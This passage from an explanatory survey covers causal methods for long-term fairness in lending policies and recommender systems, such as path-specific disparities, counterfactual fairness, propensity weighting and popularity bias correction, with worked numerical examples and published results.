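In simulated lending records, the doubly robust estimate had smaller errors than the fitted model alone for both groups, and it led to better policies. The estimate requires some randomness in the old policy, because a bank with a strict cut-off has no loans to applicants below that cut-off to learn from. Similar corrections exist for recommender system logs.

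### Following an inherited gap through later decisions

Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, define long-term fairness as a path-specific effect, meaning the part of a causal effect that travels along chosen arrows. They choose a later round t\* and compare its acceptance rate under two sets of starting scores:

long-term disparity = P(accepted in round t\* | B's starting scores) − P(accepted in round t\* | A's starting scores).

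In both cases, the bank treats every applicant as a member of A, so the difference comes only from the starting scores and their later effects. In the example with high and low scores, the long-term disparity is 18 points in round one and 12.2 points in round two.

Their short-term disparity, conversely, keeps A's scores and changes only the group the bank sees, so it is zero for a bank that ignores group membership. If the bank instead accepted 95 percent of B's high scorers and 40 percent of B's low scorers, the short-term disparity in round one would be 8 points.

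Designers can also leave out paths through attributes that they consider a legitimate basis for decisions and that change only for outside reasons. This choice can determine the result, because if the bank classes income as legitimate, the measure omits any inequality that reaches its decisions through income.

Hu and Zhang train a policy to be accurate and to keep both disparities small, with a fixed weight on each aim. The setting is performative, meaning that the policy changes the scores it will later be applied to. To account for this, they train a policy, use the causal graph to simulate the population it would produce, and retrain on that population, repeating the last two steps until the policy stops changing. In their tests, the process converged when decisions had a fairly small effect on applicants' later features.

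They tested it on simulated loans to 5,000 people over five rounds, and on a four-round simulation that started from the records of 3,000 Taiwanese credit card customers. The other methods treated all the rounds as one fixed dataset. The table shows the change in long-term disparity from the first round to the last, and the accuracy in the last round.

| Method | Simulated loans: disparity | Accuracy | Taiwanese data: disparity | Accuracy |
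|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.058 → 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.038 → 0.433 | 0.816 |
| With demographic parity | 0.180 → 0.481 | 0.725 | 0.038 → 0.397 | 0.841 |
| With equality of opportunity | 0.080 → 0.352 | 0.814 | 0.006 → 0.295 | 0.813 |
| Hu and Zhang | 0.040 → 0.002 | 0.692 | 0.064 → 0.003 | 0.687 |

Hu and Zhang's policy was the only one whose disparity shrank, but it was also the least accurate. The researchers also gave it the true rule for how people's features change. In the simulated loans, that rule raises one group's financial status by 1.0 each round and the other's by 0.2, whatever the bank decides. The growing disparity under the other methods therefore comes at least partly from this built-in difference.

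The new policy made almost no direct use of group membership, so it probably reached equal decisions by giving little weight to the features in which the groups differed. That would help explain the loss of accuracy. It also means the groups' finances may have stayed far apart even though their acceptance rates converged.

### When ignoring group membership keeps a gap open

Hu and Zhang cite the American Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which prohibits lenders from letting race, age or religion influence their decisions. But Hu, Wu and Zhang (2024) warn in *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models* that if group membership can't directly affect decisions, changing the decision rule may not be enough to achieve long-term fairness.

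In the example with high and low scores, a bank that ignores group membership closes the gap fastest by accepting every low scorer. The gap falls from 30 points to 12 after one round, 4.8 after two and 1.9 after three. A bank that considers group membership can close it in one round by accepting every low scorer from A and none from B, which leaves both groups with 66 percent high scorers. But the low scorers it refuses in B would have gained just as much from a loan, and they did nothing to cause the gap.

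In this case, the dispute is about speed and who bears the cost. The dispute changes if loans also help the groups differently. Suppose an accepted low scorer from A has a 40 percent chance of a high score next time, instead of 50 percent. Accepting every low scorer then leaves a permanent gap of about three points. To close it, the bank has to treat the groups differently, or someone has to find out why the loans help A less.

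### Direct and indirect effects on well-being

Deng, Jiang and colleagues provide a way to detect such differences from data. They define the well-being gap as the difference between the groups' expected returns, and split each round's part of it into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is what members of A would gain if they had the same scores and decisions as now, but received the rewards that members of B get:

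direct effect = Σₛ,ₐ (E[R | B, s, a] − E[R | A, s, a]) P(s, a | A).

Here R is the reward to the applicant, s is the score and a is the decision. Suppose that a loan pays for a training course, and that employers pay members of A less afterwards. The first round might then look like this:

| Score and decision | Share of A | Share of B | Value to a member of A | Value to a member of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
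| High, accepted | 36% | 63% | 8 | 10 |
| Low, accepted | 18% | 9% | 4 | 5 |
| Refused | 46% | 28% | 0 | 0 |

The average value is 3.60 in A and 6.75 in B, a gap of 3.15. The direct effect is 0.36 × 2 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.90. The remaining 2.25 is the indirect effect, which comes from the groups' different scores and the decisions that follow from them. Deng and colleagues measure the indirect effect in the opposite direction, as −2.25, so in their notation the gap is the direct effect minus the indirect effect.

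Every quantity in the formula is an average or proportion that researchers can estimate from records. Someone who rejects the idea of intervening on race can still read the 0.90 as a comparison between people with the same scores and decisions. The causal reading also requires the state to include every relevant variable. If A's members earn less because they take shorter courses, and the records don't show course length, the formula counts the difference as unequal treatment by employers.

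Deng and colleagues say that an environment has dynamics fairness if no arrow runs directly from the group to the reward or to the next state. A nonzero direct effect on either shows a violation, but a zero effect does not prove that the dynamics are fair, because differences can cancel in the average. In the example, the average would be zero if accepted high scorers gained 1 more in B than in A and accepted low scorers gained 2 less.

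Deng and colleagues argue that when the dynamics are unfair, equal well-being requires unequal decisions to compensate the disadvantaged group. When the dynamics are fair, a system should minimize unequal treatment, and once the groups' states are equal, any remaining gap comes from the system's own decisions. Their algorithm, InsightFair, learns a model of the environment and repeatedly estimates the direct effects. If it finds a violation, it allows different decisions for the two groups. Otherwise, it makes the same decisions for both groups once their states are nearly equal.

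The researchers tested these ideas in a simulation where an agent allocates resources to incidents, such as rat infestations, in two communities. They varied how much the environment favoured one community. The estimated direct effects were close to zero when the environment favoured neither community, and grew with the size of the advantage.

In an unfair environment, InsightFair considerably reduced the well-being gap between two communities and received slightly less reward than PETS, a standard algorithm that ignores fairness. A version of PETS that aimed for equal states also reduced the gap, but lost more reward by holding back the better-off community. In a fair environment with unequal starting points, InsightFair made the same decisions for both communities in most steps, while PETS treated them differently throughout. The researchers set all the differences between the communities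 themselves, so these tests do not show how well InsightFair works when variables are missing.

### Equal gains in qualification

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, look at how much a policy improves people's qualifications. Qualification gain parity requires the average total gain to be the same in both groups. To see where the gains come from, they compare the real policy with a policy that refuses everyone, and with a hypothetical mixture in which people's scores develop under the real policy but each round's gain is what it would have been after a refusal. This splits the total into three parts:

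- the direct part is the immediate gain from acceptances
- the delayed part is the change in later gains because earlier acceptances moved people to different states
- the spurious part is the gain that would have occurred if the bank had refused everyone.

In the example with high and low scores, let the gain be the rise in the share of high scorers. Acceptance raises a low scorer's chance of a high score by 40 points and makes no difference to a high scorer. In round one, 60 percent of A have low scores and the bank accepts 30 percent of them, so the direct part for A is 0.6 × 0.3 × 40 = 7.2 points. Over two rounds, the gains in percentage points are:

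| Part of the gain | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | +13.3 | +7.2 |
| Delayed | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| Spurious | +3.6 | −7.2 |
| Total | +15.5 | −0.7 |

The delayed part is negative because people who already have a high score can only stay there or fall. The spurious part favours A because, even without loans, A has more low scorers who might rise and fewer high scorers who might fall.

Qualification gain parity is not met here, although the gap between the groups has shrunk from 30 points to 13.9. A policy that closes an inherited gap must give the groups unequal gains, so it is unfair by the basic measure. Lear and Zhang therefore define a second version that adds the starting difference. In the example, this version equals the remaining gap of 13.9 points.

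Lear and Zhang also connect their measure to benefit fairness, a criterion proposed by Plecko and Bareinboim that requires people who would benefit equally from acceptance to have the same chance of it, whatever their group. The bank in the example satisfies this criterion because it accepts low scorers from both groups at the same rate. The direct parts are still unequal because A has more people who benefit from a loan. Lear and Zhang show that benefit fairness makes the direct parts equal when people at each level of benefit are equally common in both groups over time. Accepting every low scorer from A and none from B, which closed the gap in one round, violates benefit fairness as much as possible. But the criterion allows different treatment of people with the same score if a loan would help one of them more.

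In three lending simulations, Lear and Zhang trained one version of PPO to equalise gains and another to pursue benefit fairness as well. Both produced smaller differences in gains between groups than plain PPO, A-PPO and a version of F-PPO, as expected, since none of those methods is designed to equalise gains. The first version's profits were competitive, and adding benefit fairness tended to lower them. Training reduced the direct part of the difference in gains more than the delayed part. When they included the starting difference, both versions also brought the groups' score distributions closer together than the other methods.

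Their results depend on how they measure a gain. They use the change in the cube of the score level, because progress is harder at higher levels. A rise from level 5 to level 6 counts 13 times as much as a rise from level 1 to level 2, so a group that starts lower has to climb more levels for its gain to count as equal.

### Equality in causes that nobody can observe

A credit score is only a sign of someone's circumstances, and people with the same score can be in unequal circumstances. *Tier Balancing* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore sets a target for a hidden variable, the tier, which represents something like socio-economic status. The tier H affects a person's observed features and is the probability that the person would repay. A sequence of decisions achieves tier balancing if, at the end, a person's tier is statistically independent of their group.

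In their model, the tier changes by

new H = H × (1 ± α_D ± α_Y), up to a maximum of 1.

The first sign is plus after an approval and minus after a refusal. The second is plus if the person would repay and minus otherwise, even if the bank refused the loan and will never find out. If both α's are 0.1, approving someone who repays multiplies the tier by 1.2, and refusing someone who would have defaulted multiplies it by 0.8. In the other two cases, the effects cancel, so the tier stays the same.

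Tang and colleagues prove that one round of decisions generally can't achieve tier balancing. Suppose a person has a tier of 0.40 as a member of A and would have had 0.55 as a member of B. After one round, the first tier becomes 0.32, 0.40 or 0.48, and the second becomes 0.44, 0.55 or 0.66, so the two can't be equal. One round could make them equal for everyone only if each person's two tiers started in one of a few exact ratios, or in an extreme case, such as when everybody would repay and only one group gets approved.

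This is consistent with the example in which a bank closed a gap in one round, because that example had only two possible scores and required only equal shares of high scorers in the two groups. Tang and colleagues' proof compares the tiers that the same person would have in either group. That is stricter than their own definition, because two groups can have the same distribution of tiers even if individual members would have had different tiers in the other group.

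The paper also examines which policies at least bring the tiers closer together. Under its assumptions, a bank that perfectly predicts repayment widens the gap between them, even though it satisfies equality of opportunity. With both α's at 0.1, a person with a tier of 0.7 has a 0.7 probability of being approved and repaying, so their expected tier rises to 0.756. The expected tier of a person who starts at 0.4 falls to 0.384.

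A counterfactually fair policy gives each person the decision they would have received as a member of the other group. Tang and colleagues prove that such a policy can narrow the gap between the groups under certain conditions, one of which is that repayment itself has no effect on a person's tier. They also simulated the policy for 20 rounds, using American credit scores from 2003 as starting tiers. The gap shrank until about round 12 and then grew again, so an evaluation that stopped at round 12 would have missed the reversal. The simulated tiers follow a formula that Tang and colleagues adapted from models of evolution and did not estimate from data on borrowers.

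### Removing the influence of group from the data

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, developed a way to learn counterfactually fair policies over many steps. Their main case is PowerED, a programme to reduce opioid misuse. Each week, PowerED used reinforcement learning to choose whether each patient got a recorded call of under five minutes, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute call with a counsellor. Wang and colleagues were concerned that patients from some groups might under-report pain, and they cite research that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain. A policy that relies on reported pain could therefore give Hispanic patients fewer calls with counsellors, even if it never uses their ethnicity as an input.

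One method replaces each patient's state with a list of the state the patient would have had in each group. Suppose the average first pain score is 5 in group A and 6 in group B. A patient in A who reports 7 is 2 above the group's average and would have reported 8 in B, so the list is (7, 8). A patient in B who reports 8 gets the same list, so a policy that uses only the list can't distinguish between them.

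For later weeks, the method uses a model of how pain changes in each group. If the model predicts 6 for the patient in A and she reports 5.5, her report is 0.5 below the prediction. If the model predicts 6.8 for her had she been in B, the method subtracts the same 0.5, and the new list is (5.5, 6.3). An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then learn from the lists. *PyCFRL* (2025) is a software library for this procedure.

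Wang and colleagues' method assumes that a patient's deviation from the prediction would be the same size in either group. In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make the weaker assumption that the patient would keep the same rank among comparable patients. If scores average 5 in both groups but are twice as spread out in B as in A, a patient who scores 6 in A would score 7 in B under this assumption, and 6 under Wang and colleagues' method.

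Both papers tested their methods on records of 207 PowerED patients over 12 weeks. They measured unfairness as the share of decisions that would change if the patient belonged to the other group. Policies that used group membership directly scored between 35 and 66 percent. The other results were:

| Group defined by | Wang and colleagues: group left out | Their method | Zhang and colleagues: group left out | Wang's method | Zhang's method |
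|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 10% | 6% | 17% | 14% | 11% |
| Ethnicity | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| Age | 10% | 8% | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| Sex | 8% | 7% | 6% | 7% | 9% |

Leaving out group membership removed most of the unfairness. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, it was the best method for sex, possibly because pain scores hardly differed between men and women, so the more complex methods mainly added estimation errors. Wang and colleagues' method also lost its benefit for ethnicity in the second analysis.

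Nobody can observe how a patient would have scored in another group, so both papers had to estimate this to measure unfairness. Zhang and colleagues used their own method for these estimates, which may favour it in the comparison. It is also hard to tell from the data how much fairness reduces the benefit to patients, because the estimated benefit was around 57 for every learned policy and only about 1 percent lower when the calls were chosen at random.

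A lender that uses counterfactual fairness can cause the same harm that Liu and colleagues found under demographic parity. In the first round, the lists have the same distribution in both groups, so the groups have equal acceptance rates, but a raised score on the list does not make an applicant in A more likely to repay. The method also needs each person's group to calculate the list, so a rule against any use of group membership might forbid it.

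Counterfactual fairness in this form does not make up for earlier unfairness either, because Wang and colleagues hold past decisions fixed when they imagine a patient in another group. If the system wrongly denied someone a counsellor for six weeks, the method compares that person with a patient in the other group who also went six weeks without one. Wang and colleagues describe a stricter definition that would correct for past decisions, but the best policy under it would achieve less for patients overall.

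## How do causal methods correct the data that recommenders learn from?

Users can click a video only if the recommender shows it to them, so when a recommender learns from past clicks, the videos it showed earlier affect what it recommends next. A missing click is also ambiguous because the user may have disliked the video or not noticed it.

*Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes a news site that ranks 20 articles by how many people have read them so far. The first visitor sees the articles in random order and reads the one in third place. The next visitor sees that article at the top, where people are most likely to notice it. However many visitors arrive, the read counts never come to reflect the share of people who want to read each article.

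Popularity can raise an item's clicks by two routes. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, draw a causal graph that amounts to this:

popularity → exposure → click

popularity → click

user's taste → click

In the causal graph, the direct arrow from popularity to clicks represents conformity, since some people choose what others have chosen. The arrow from popularity to exposure means the recommender shows popular items more often. Popularity is therefore a confounder, a common cause of exposure and clicks. Each click also adds to an item's popularity in the next round. FCPO, the constrained method for recommendations, limits how often popular items appear but does not remove the popularity bias from the clicks it learns from.

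### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Suppose a service with 1,000 users shows video A to 100 of them and video B to only 20, and each video gets 10 clicks. Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the probability that the user would see the video, called the propensity. Each click on A counts as 10 because A's propensity is 0.1, and each click on B counts as 50 because its propensity is 0.02. The weighted totals are 100 and 500, so an estimated 10 percent of all users would click on A if they saw it, and 50 percent would click on B.

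Dividing clicks by views would give the same answer here. The weights become necessary when the service is more likely to show B to some users than to others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 users are fans of B's genre, and the service showed B to 10 fans and 10 other people. Nine of the fans clicked, and one of the others did. A fan had a 1 in 10 chance of seeing B, and anyone else had a 1 in 90 chance, so the weighted total is 9 × 10 + 1 × 90 = 180 clicks. An estimated 18 percent of all users would therefore click on B, whereas dividing clicks by views would give 50 percent.

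The method needs the right probabilities, and every user must have some chance of seeing every item. If the service picks videos at random with probabilities that it records, unmeasured causes of clicks don't bias the estimate, because they didn't affect who saw what. An outside researcher usually has to estimate the probabilities. If the log did not record who the fans were, every click on B would count as 50 again, and the estimate would go back to 50 percent.

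Large weights also make the estimates unstable. In the first example, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for A and 16 for B. For a video that only two of the 1,000 users saw, a single click would change the estimate by 50 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that propensity weighting seldom works well in practice, because of this instability and because the propensities are hard to estimate.

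### FairCo

Morik and colleagues built propensity weighting into FairCo, an algorithm that learns which items are relevant while it controls their exposure. The propensity here is the chance that a user looks at an item's position in the list. After τ users, the estimated relevance of item d is

R̂(d) = (1/τ) Σₜ cₜ(d) / pₜ(d),

where cₜ(d) is 1 if user t clicks the item and 0 otherwise, and pₜ(d) is the probability that the user looks at it. A user who wants the item clicks with probability p, and the click counts as 1/p, so the expected contribution is exactly 1. A user who does not want it contributes 0. The average is therefore an unbiased estimate of the share of users who want the item. In the paper's simulations, users look at position k with probability 1/log₂(k + 1), so a click in first place counts as 1 and a click in fifteenth place counts as 4. For personalised rankings, a neural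 network learns each user's tastes from similarly weighted clicks.

But accurate estimates do not make exposure fair. Morik and colleagues give the example of ten right-leaning articles that 51 percent of readers want and ten left-leaning articles that the other 49 percent want. Sorting by relevance puts all the right-leaning articles in the top ten places. Under their formula for attention, the average right-leaning article gets 82 percent more exposure than the average left-leaning one, although it is only 4 percent more relevant.

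FairCo's target is exposure in proportion to merit, where a group's merit is the average relevance of its items. The disparity between groups i and j is

D(i, j) = (average exposure of i) / (merit of i) − (average exposure of j) / (merit of j).

FairCo then sorts the items by

score = estimated relevance + λ × (users so far) × (disparity between the best-served group and the item's own group).

Multiplying a group's average shortfall in exposure by the number of users gives its accumulated shortfall. Each item's bonus is proportional to its group's accumulated shortfall, so items in the best-served group get no bonus. The researchers tried several values of λ, and 0.01 worked well in all their experiments.

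In the news example, suppose λ is 0.01 and the relevance estimates are already correct. Each visitor who sees the right-leaning articles on top adds 0.38 to the debt and 0.0038 to the score of every left-leaning article. After six visitors, the bonus is 0.023, more than the 0.02 difference in relevance, so the seventh visitor sees the left-leaning articles first. That reduces the debt enough to put the right-leaning articles back on top for the eighth. From then on, the two groups roughly alternate, with the right-leaning articles on top for about 53 percent of visitors. The debt stays close to 2, so the average disparity falls to about 0.002 after 1,000 visitors.

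In a test with real news articles and simulated readers, the error in estimated relevance stayed at about 0.25 when articles were ranked by raw clicks, while the weighted estimate's error approached zero. But ranking by the weighted estimate alone was only slightly fairer than ranking by raw clicks. FairCo greatly reduced the disparity and lost little ranking quality. It also kept the disparity low when the first readers all leaned right, which gave right-leaning articles an early lead. In a second test, with 100 films from five studios, FairCo again made exposure fairer at a small loss in ranking quality. A version that allocated clicks in proportion to merit could make exposure less fair, so a service has to choose between fair exposure and fair clicks.

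In *Fairness of Exposure in Dynamic Recommendation*, Mansoury and Mobasher (2023) also found that keeping a running total of exposure helped. They simulated 600 rounds of film recommendations with a method that spreads exposure evenly within each round. The method kept no record of earlier rounds, so it could favour the same films repeatedly. A version that gave less exposure to films with a high running total spread exposure more evenly over the long run, with similar accuracy. This version did not use a causal model.

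FairCo estimates relevance using a formula for how often people look at each position. If people look at a low position half as often as the formula assumes, FairCo will set both the estimated relevance of an item there and its fair share of exposure at half what they should be. Unmeasured causes of attention create a similar error. An article with a striking picture may draw more looks than others in the same position, and FairCo would count the extra clicks as relevance. The simulated readers followed the formula, so the tests do not show how much such errors matter.

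### Adjusting for popularity

Instead of weighting clicks, a service can compare items at the same level of popularity. Suppose people click more on videos that are trending, and the service mostly showed A while it was trending and B while it was not:

| | Click rate while trending | Click rate otherwise | Share of views while trending | Overall click rate | Adjusted click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
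| A | 12% | 6% | 90% | 11.4% | 9% |
| B | 15% | 7.5% | 10% | 8.25% | 11.25% |

A has the higher overall click rate, although people prefer B in both conditions. The last column gives both videos the same half-and-half mix of trending and ordinary views, and B comes out ahead. In general, the adjustment is

P(click | do(user, item)) = Σ_z P(click | user, item, popularity z) P(z).

The "do" marks a hard intervention, as if the service had shown the item regardless of its popularity. The formula averages over the same distribution of popularity for every item.

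PDA, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, models the chance of a click as

match between user and item × popularity^γ.

If γ is 0.5, an item that is four times as popular as another gets twice as many clicks for the same match. Averaging the popularity term over all levels of popularity gives the same number for every item, so the service can drop the term and rank items by the match alone.

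PDA can then multiply the match by a forecast of the item's popularity. Zhang and colleagues argue that some items are popular because they are good or reflect a current trend. In their tests on data from Kwai, Douban and Tencent, this step made recommendations more accurate. But it also gives popular items back some of their exposure, so PDA is a method for improving accuracy and does not guarantee fair exposure.

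PDA's adjustment assumes that popularity is the only common cause of exposure and clicks. This assumption could fail on the day of a football final. If a service promotes football videos and viewers are unusually keen to watch them, the videos get more clicks than equally popular ones. PDA would attribute the extra clicks to a better match with users' tastes.

Counterfactual methods subtract popularity's estimated effect from a recommender's scores. In one design, a film's score is its match with the user multiplied by a popularity factor. A popular film with a match of 5 and a factor of 0.9 scores 4.5, and an obscure film with a match of 7 and a factor of 0.6 scores 4.2. The method then calculates what each film would score if every match were at a reference value of 4, which gives 3.6 and 2.4. Subtracting these amounts leaves 0.9 for the popular film and 1.8 for the obscure one, so the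 obscure film now ranks higher. This works only if the factor reflects popularity and not quality. If unmeasured quality made a film popular, the method penalises the film for that quality. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) tries to separate quality from current popularity. It also tracks a personal measure of popularity for each user, because earlier corrections treated all users alike and ignored changes over time.

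When groups of users click on different things, *Long-Term Fairness-Aware Recommendation via Adaptive Fairness Metric Selection* (2026) uses a causal test to choose the fairness measure. If group membership affects clicks through people's tastes, the method trains a policy for equality of opportunity. If group membership still predicts clicks after accounting for taste and exposure, the method treats the link as spurious, for example because of a hidden common cause, and trains for demographic parity.

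The test depends on a good measure of taste, which comes from matrix factorisation. If this measure misses a real difference in taste, the method would wrongly require equal recommendations. If matrix factorisation is trained on biased clicks, the measure can also count the effects of past exposure as taste, and the test may then miss the bias it is meant to detect.

### Training a policy on logs without favouring popular items

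Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on logged data. One approach, used with KuaiSim, trains the policy on a user model that was itself trained on the logs. The model's predictions are least reliable for videos that the old system rarely showed. A policy that maximises predicted reward tends to pick videos whose appeal the model has overestimated.

The standard remedy is to be cautious about uncertain predictions, as in a method called MOPO, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.60 for a popular video, with an uncertainty of 0.02, and 0.70 for a rare one, with an uncertainty of 0.20. Subtracting the uncertainty leaves 0.58 and 0.50, so the policy picks the popular video. In *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed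 that a stronger penalty made a policy recommend more videos from the most common categories. The Matthew effect is the tendency of the rich to get richer.

Their method, DORL, keeps the penalty and adds a term for variety:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ₁ × uncertainty + λ₂ × entropy.

The entropy measures how varied the old system's recommendations were in the current state. To estimate it, DORL searches the logs for times when users had just seen the same few videos, in any order, and counts which videos the system showed next. The entropy is low if the next video was nearly always the same and high if many different videos followed.

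This term is the same for every video the policy could choose in a given state, so it affects choices only through the states they lead to. Suppose the popular video leads to a state with an entropy of 0.3 and the rare one to a state with 0.9. If λ₂ is 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.9, the next step adds 0.05 to the popular video's value and 0.16 to the rare one's. This brings the totals to 0.63 and 0.66, so the policy picks the rare video, provided the two are otherwise equal.

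Gao and colleagues tested DORL on KuaiRec, where 1,411 users watched all 3,327 videos, and on KuaiRand, which includes videos shown at random. The test data therefore largely avoid the exposure bias of ordinary logs. The table compares four methods that share the same basic user model. The dominant categories are the most popular ones and together cover 80 percent of the items in the training data.

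| Method | KuaiRec: reward per session | From dominant categories | KuaiRand: reward per session | From dominant categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (MBPO) | 12.0 | 36% | 10.9 | 31% |
| Uncertainty penalty (MOPO) | 11.4 | 48% | 10.9 | 34% |
| Propensity weighting | 12.8 | 22% | 3.6 | 20% |
| DORL | 20.5 | 38% | 11.9 | 30% |

DORL recommended fewer videos from dominant categories than MOPO did, but about as many as the method with no correction, so it mostly undid the increase that caution had caused. Propensity weighting reduced the dominance of these categories much further but earned little reward on KuaiRand. Gao and colleagues attribute the low reward to its unstable estimates.

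DORL earned much more reward than the other methods on KuaiRec because its sessions lasted longer. It earned no more per recommendation than the method with no correction. The simulated users left as soon as a category reappeared within a few recommendations, which favours any method that varies its recommendations. When Gao and colleagues made the simulated users more tolerant of repetition, other methods that used a user model earned more than DORL.

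Some evidence from real users supports such a rule. In logs from Kuaishou and the music site Last.fm, people who saw or heard more repeated content on a given day were less likely to return the next day. Gao and colleagues compared people with similar levels of activity, but unmeasured differences could still explain the pattern. Someone with narrow interests, for example, might both see more repetition and have less reason to come back. Repetition also differs from popularity, because a service can recommend an obscure category repeatedly.

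DORL does not correct for unmeasured causes. If the old system showed a video mainly to people who were already keen on it, for reasons the logs do not record, the user model will overestimate its appeal to everyone else. The uncertainty penalty may not detect this, because models trained on the same biased data can make the same wrong prediction.

### Corrections over repeated retraining

A service retrains its recommender on the clicks that its own recommendations produce. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, give the example of two users who both like drama, while one also likes horror and the other science fiction. If the service happens to show both of them a drama first, they both rate it highly, so the service keeps recommending dramas and never collects the data that would show their tastes differ.

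CAFL divides each film rating by the probability that the system would recommend that film, given the preferences it inferred in the previous round. The system used those preferences to make the recommendation, so it can calculate this probability. Ordinary propensity weighting fails if the system never recommends the same film twice, because a film's probability drops to zero once it has been recommended. For those films, CAFL reuses the user's earlier rating, assuming that the user would still rate the film the same way. It also assumes that recommending one film doesn't affect the ratings of others in the same round, and that nothing outside the inferred preferences influences both recommendations and ratings.

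In two simulations with repeated retraining, CAFL predicted ratings more accurately than the same recommender without a correction. A version that learned from randomly chosen films was usually more accurate still. Krauth and colleagues also measured how much different users' recommendations overlapped. CAFL reduced the overlap in the simulation based on MovieLens ratings but increased it in the other, where learning from random films also increased it. Feedback loops are therefore not the only reason users receive similar recommendations.

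Few researchers test corrections over several rounds of simulation or on live users. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite a survey of popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies used offline tests without updating the model. Their own review found 24 such studies of corrections among 347 papers. Five of the 24 used reweighting and two used other causal methods. Only two of these seven, both on reweighting, measured fairness as well as performance. The review is not exhaustive, since it omits CAFL, but Krauth and colleagues did not measure whether CAFL gave groups of items fair exposure either.

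## What do these methods assume about how people respond?

The long-term effects of a policy depend on what people do after each decision. A refused applicant may try harder or give up, and a viewer may leave a service or come to like what it recommends. Researchers rarely have data on these responses, so they have to make assumptions. The table lists six common assumptions, with examples from the methods described so far.

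| Question | Common assumption | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Do tastes change? | Krauth and colleagues assume a user would rate the same film the same way later | Xia and colleagues' recommender steers users' tastes towards long-tail videos |
| Does the present state contain everything that matters? | In an MDP, two applicants with the same state respond alike, even if one has had five refusals | Past decisions also affect the response |
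| Are the transitions known? | Hu and Zhang gave their policy the true rule for how people's features change | A-PPO learns by trial and error in a simulator |
| Do groups respond alike? | Wen and colleagues use the same transitions for both groups | Deng and colleagues let the same decision affect two communities differently |
| Does the pool of people change? | Hu and Zhang simulate the same 5,000 people in every round | KuaiSim's viewers leave when they are dissatisfied |
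| Do people try to influence the decision? | In Liu and colleagues' model, scores change only through loans | Applicants adapt their behaviour to the cut-off |

### When acceptance helps and when it discourages

In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) show that the same fairness rule can narrow or widen a gap between groups, depending on how people's qualifications change from one round to the next. In their model, each person is either qualified or unqualified, and the decision-maker sees only a score that is an imperfect sign of which. A person's chance of being qualified in the next round depends on their group, whether they are qualified now, and whether they were accepted.

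Acceptance may help people become or stay qualified, because a loan or a college place brings resources and encouragement, but it may also reduce their motivation to do so. Suppose equally qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups, but the groups differ in how likely people are to become or stay qualified after the same decision. Zhang and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equality of opportunity then never widen the long-run gap in qualification if the helpful effect dominates, and never narrow it if the loss of motivation dominates. The proof covers cases where the population has only one possible equilibrium.

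A simplified example shows why. Without a fairness rule, a lender accepts 30 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B. With demographic parity, it accepts half of each. It accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. These are the chances that a refused person will be qualified in the next round:

| | A, unqualified now | A, qualified now | B, unqualified now | B, qualified now |
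|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance helps | 10% | 60% | 20% | 70% |
| Acceptance discourages | 30% | 80% | 40% | 90% |

Acceptance adds 20 percentage points to each chance in the first row and subtracts 20 from each in the second. If u is a group's average chance for unqualified people and q is its average chance for qualified people, the share of qualified people settles at u / (1 + u − q). The long-run results are:

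| | Qualified without parity | Gap | Qualified with parity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance helps | A 32%, B 68% | 36 points | A 40%, B 60% | 20 points |
| Acceptance discourages | A 48%, B 52% | 4 points | A 40%, B 60% | 20 points |

Parity moves acceptances from B to A, which helps A in the first case and hurts it in the second. A lender that wrongly assumed the first case would expect parity to nearly halve the gap, but parity would make it five times as large.

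The effect of a fairness rule also depends on whether equally qualified people in the two groups tend to get the same scores. Suppose they don't, but the groups would end up equally qualified without any fairness rule. Zhang and colleagues prove that either fairness rule would then make the groups unequally qualified.

Unequal treatment can sometimes close a gap that parity leaves open. In the example where acceptance helps, accepting everyone in A and half of B would bring both groups to a long-run qualification rate of 60 percent. But if A's transitions are so poor that its highest possible long-run rate is below B's lowest, no choice of cut-offs can make the groups equal. The transitions themselves would then have to change, for example through training for borrowers. In the model, raising any of a group's transition probabilities raises its long-run qualification rate.

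Some populations never settle. Zhang and colleagues also simulated jail decisions, starting from American records on reoffending. When they assumed that jail reduces later reoffending, the reoffending rate kept oscillating in 29 percent of the 125 sets of transitions they tried. A high rate led to more jail sentences, which lowered the rate, which led to fewer sentences. The rate never oscillated when they assumed that jail increases reoffending.

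### When badly served people leave

The people in that model stay whatever happens to them. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018), users who get poor service may leave, and the provider retrains its model on those who remain. For each group,

users next round = users now × retention rate + newcomers,

and the retention rate falls as the group's error rate rises. Suppose each group has 1,000 newcomers per round, and the share of users who leave equals the error rate. A group with a 10 percent error rate settles at 10,000 users, and a group with a 50 percent error rate settles at 2,000. A model that minimises the average error then gives the first group five times as much weight as the second.

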